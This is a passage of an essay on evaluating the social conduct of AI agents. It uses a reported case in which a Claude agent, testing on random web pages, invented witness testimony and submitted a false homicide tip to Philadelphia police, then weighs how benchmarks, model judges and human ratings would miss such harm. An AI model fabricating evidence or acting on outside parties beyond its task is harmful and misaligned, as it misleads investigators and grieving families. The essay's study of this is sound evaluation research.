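Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, an agent running Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders as if it were a possible witness. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the form was on one of them. Most people would call the agent's behavior unacceptable, but none of the benchmarks above would have recorded it.

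Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

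The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model had sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

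Judged only by its task, the model did well. It found a form, wrote something that suited the page and submitted it. The test was automatic, so the model had no user to annoy. But its mistake could have given detectives a false lead to follow and raised a family's hopes, and no user rating would have included those people.

### Checking a model judge one dimension at a time

In robot studies, distance predicted some human ratings and not others, so researchers had to validate it separately for each rating. They also have to do this for a language model that stands in for human judges. Even if GPT-4 agrees closely with people on whether an agent achieved its goal, it may still be poor at detecting broken rules.

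Rare violations make a judge's failures harder to detect. Suppose people find a serious breach of social rules in 5 out of 100 conversations. A judge that finds no breaches agrees with them on the other 95 but misses all 5. Pearson's coefficient would expose the problem, because it can't be calculated when one set of scores never varies. But a researcher who pooled all seven dimensions into one correlation might never notice. It would be better to report, for each dimension, the share of human-identified violations that the judge also found, and to add enough deliberately bad conversations to make that figure meaningful.

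*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) uses GPT-4's ratings to train agents and collects human ratings as a check. The human ratings need to come from conversations held after training, for the same reason as with a robot trained on a learned score.

The analogy with robots is limited because conversations have no physical measure, such as minimum distance, to compare with the ratings. When one model judges another, the proxy is itself an opinion. Two judges may disagree about whether a remark was rude, and only more opinions could settle it.

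Software agents leave exact records, though, so a program can count the forms an agent submitted, the messages it sent to strangers, and the times it claimed to be a person. These counts measure exposure, much as distance does. Most form submissions are harmless, but someone should look at the ones that reach the police. In Philadelphia, the record existed from the first day, but Anthropic took 72 days to find it.

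### Costs to people outside the task

Responsibility metrics for robots work only because both parties start on a collision course. A web form has no equivalent geometry, but it still makes sense to ask who had to do something, or put up with something, so that the agent could finish its task.

Time is one possible unit. Suppose an agent saves its user ten minutes by emailing 200 people to ask if they are selling a second-hand desk. If each recipient spends half a minute reading and deleting the message, the agent has used 100 minutes of other people's time. The user is delighted, and each recipient has lost too little time to complain. An evaluation that records only the user's satisfaction would count this as a success.

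SOTOPIA covers part of this. Researchers can rate both characters and compare the results, which would show whether one had gained at the other's expense. But both characters are models in a simulation that leaves out anyone outside the conversation, such as the neighbour who later rides the bicycle with bad brakes. Adding affected outsiders to the scenarios would be fairly easy, but knowing which ones to add would be harder, because an agent on the open web can reach people its designers never thought of.

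Counting only the harm that occurred also understates the harm an action could have done. The tip did little damage because it went to spam, not because the model held back. Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal can therefore be accurate and still credit the model for the recipient's spam filter, much as a robot can score well on minimum distance because a pedestrian jumped aside. An evaluation needs to record separately what happened and an estimate of what would have happened if the action hadn't been caught. Time is a poor unit for that estimate here, because a family's false hope is harder to measure in hours than a detective's work.

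### Asking people who may never know

People whom a robot passes closely find it more disturbing than onlookers do, which is a good reason to ask them. None of the benchmarks in this section includes their judgments. Munje and colleagues recruited online participants to watch recordings, and Wang and colleagues relied on annotators looking at pictures, but neither group asked the pedestrians in the scenes. Xiao and colleagues plan user studies as a next step. In SOTOPIA, the human judges read or watch an encounter between two models, so there is no affected person to ask.

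Surveying people about software agents is harder than surveying them about robots, because a person in a corridor can at least see the robot. For 81 days, the police did not know that an AI model had written to them. If a researcher had surveyed them about AI agents in August, they would not have mentioned this case, and the survey would have made agents look better behaved than they were. People who receive a message from an agent may also think a person wrote it, and their answers would then describe that imagined person.

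One of two partial substitutes is for a company to tell people what its agent did and ask for their view, as Anthropic in effect did when it notified the agencies involved. In their reply, the Philadelphia police objected to how long they had waited to be told, which a rating of the message alone would have missed. However, people who have just learned of a false murder tip will probably judge it more harshly than people who never find out, and neither reaction is simply the correct one.

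The other substitute is to recruit people in the same position, such as detectives or relatives of victims, to rate reconstructed cases before an agent goes into use. They would still be onlookers, but better informed than a general panel. A police department can give its own view more easily than that of the families it mentions. The families' view could well be different, and asking them might cause more distress than the tip did.

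### Instructions and other context

A robot's score depends on the width of the corridor and the urgency of its errand. If a language model drives the agent, the score also depends on the prompt, including parts that seem unrelated to social behaviour. Xiao and Yamasaki gave GPT-4o the same 60 pictures with different prompts, and the number of matching actions ranged from 30 to 38. The best prompt told the model to explain its reasoning and to compete against humans. For Phi-2, a small model, adding a line about competing against humans to the basic prompt reduced the matches from 26 to 16.

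With 60 pictures, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about four pictures, so the order of GPT-4o's prompts is uncertain, but the drop for Phi-2 is large. GPT-4o matched 33 references with no special prompt in this study, compared with 27 in the study by Xiao and colleagues, which used 60 pictures from the same collection. A claim that a model "is socially compliant 55 percent of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the pictures and the rules the annotators followed.

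The police case shows why context is harder to specify for software. Researchers can measure a corridor before a test, but Anthropic's test sent the model to random pages, and nobody could list in advance what submitting a form would mean on each one. Submitting a form could sign someone up for a newsletter or give evidence about a murder. A score that classed all form submissions as acceptable, or all as violations, would often be wrong.

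Reporting the context can also lead readers to excuse the agent and blame its instructions. The instructions behind the tip clearly could have been better, since they didn't forbid submitting forms and "destructive" is vague, but few people would need to be told not to invent evidence for a murder investigation. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on what people expect of one another, not on whether someone has written it into a task. An evaluation should therefore report the exact instructions and also score the agent on norms they left out, because scoring only the written rules measures obedience.

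### Raters who disagree and parties who disagree

Keeping disagreement visible is the lesson from robots that needs the least adjustment, because it concerns the raters rather than what they rate. The formulas that Munje and colleagues use for scenes would work equally well for conversations. If three out of five raters think an agent's persistence in a negotiation was rude and two think it was fair, a researcher can report that split and give a model judge partial credit for either answer. An average or a single reference answer would hide the disagreement.

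Partial credit is suitable when raters are judging the same thing and any of them might be right, but less so when they disagree because the agent treated them differently. Suppose four people use an agent to book restaurant tables and rate it highly, while a restaurant owner gives it the lowest score because it books several tables for each customer and cancels the spares. The most common rating is favourable, so the measure that allows for consensus would heavily penalise a judge for siding with the owner, even though the owner is the only one of the five the agent harmed. Ratings from users and from other affected people should stay in separate columns, however many there are of each.

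Anthropic was describing the consequences, while the Philadelphia police were objecting to the delay and to the risk that AI systems pose to investigations, so the two don't really contradict each other. Merging them into a moderate severity score would lose both points. An engineer needs to know that the spam filter worked this time, that the model made up a witness, and that nobody noticed for ten weeks.
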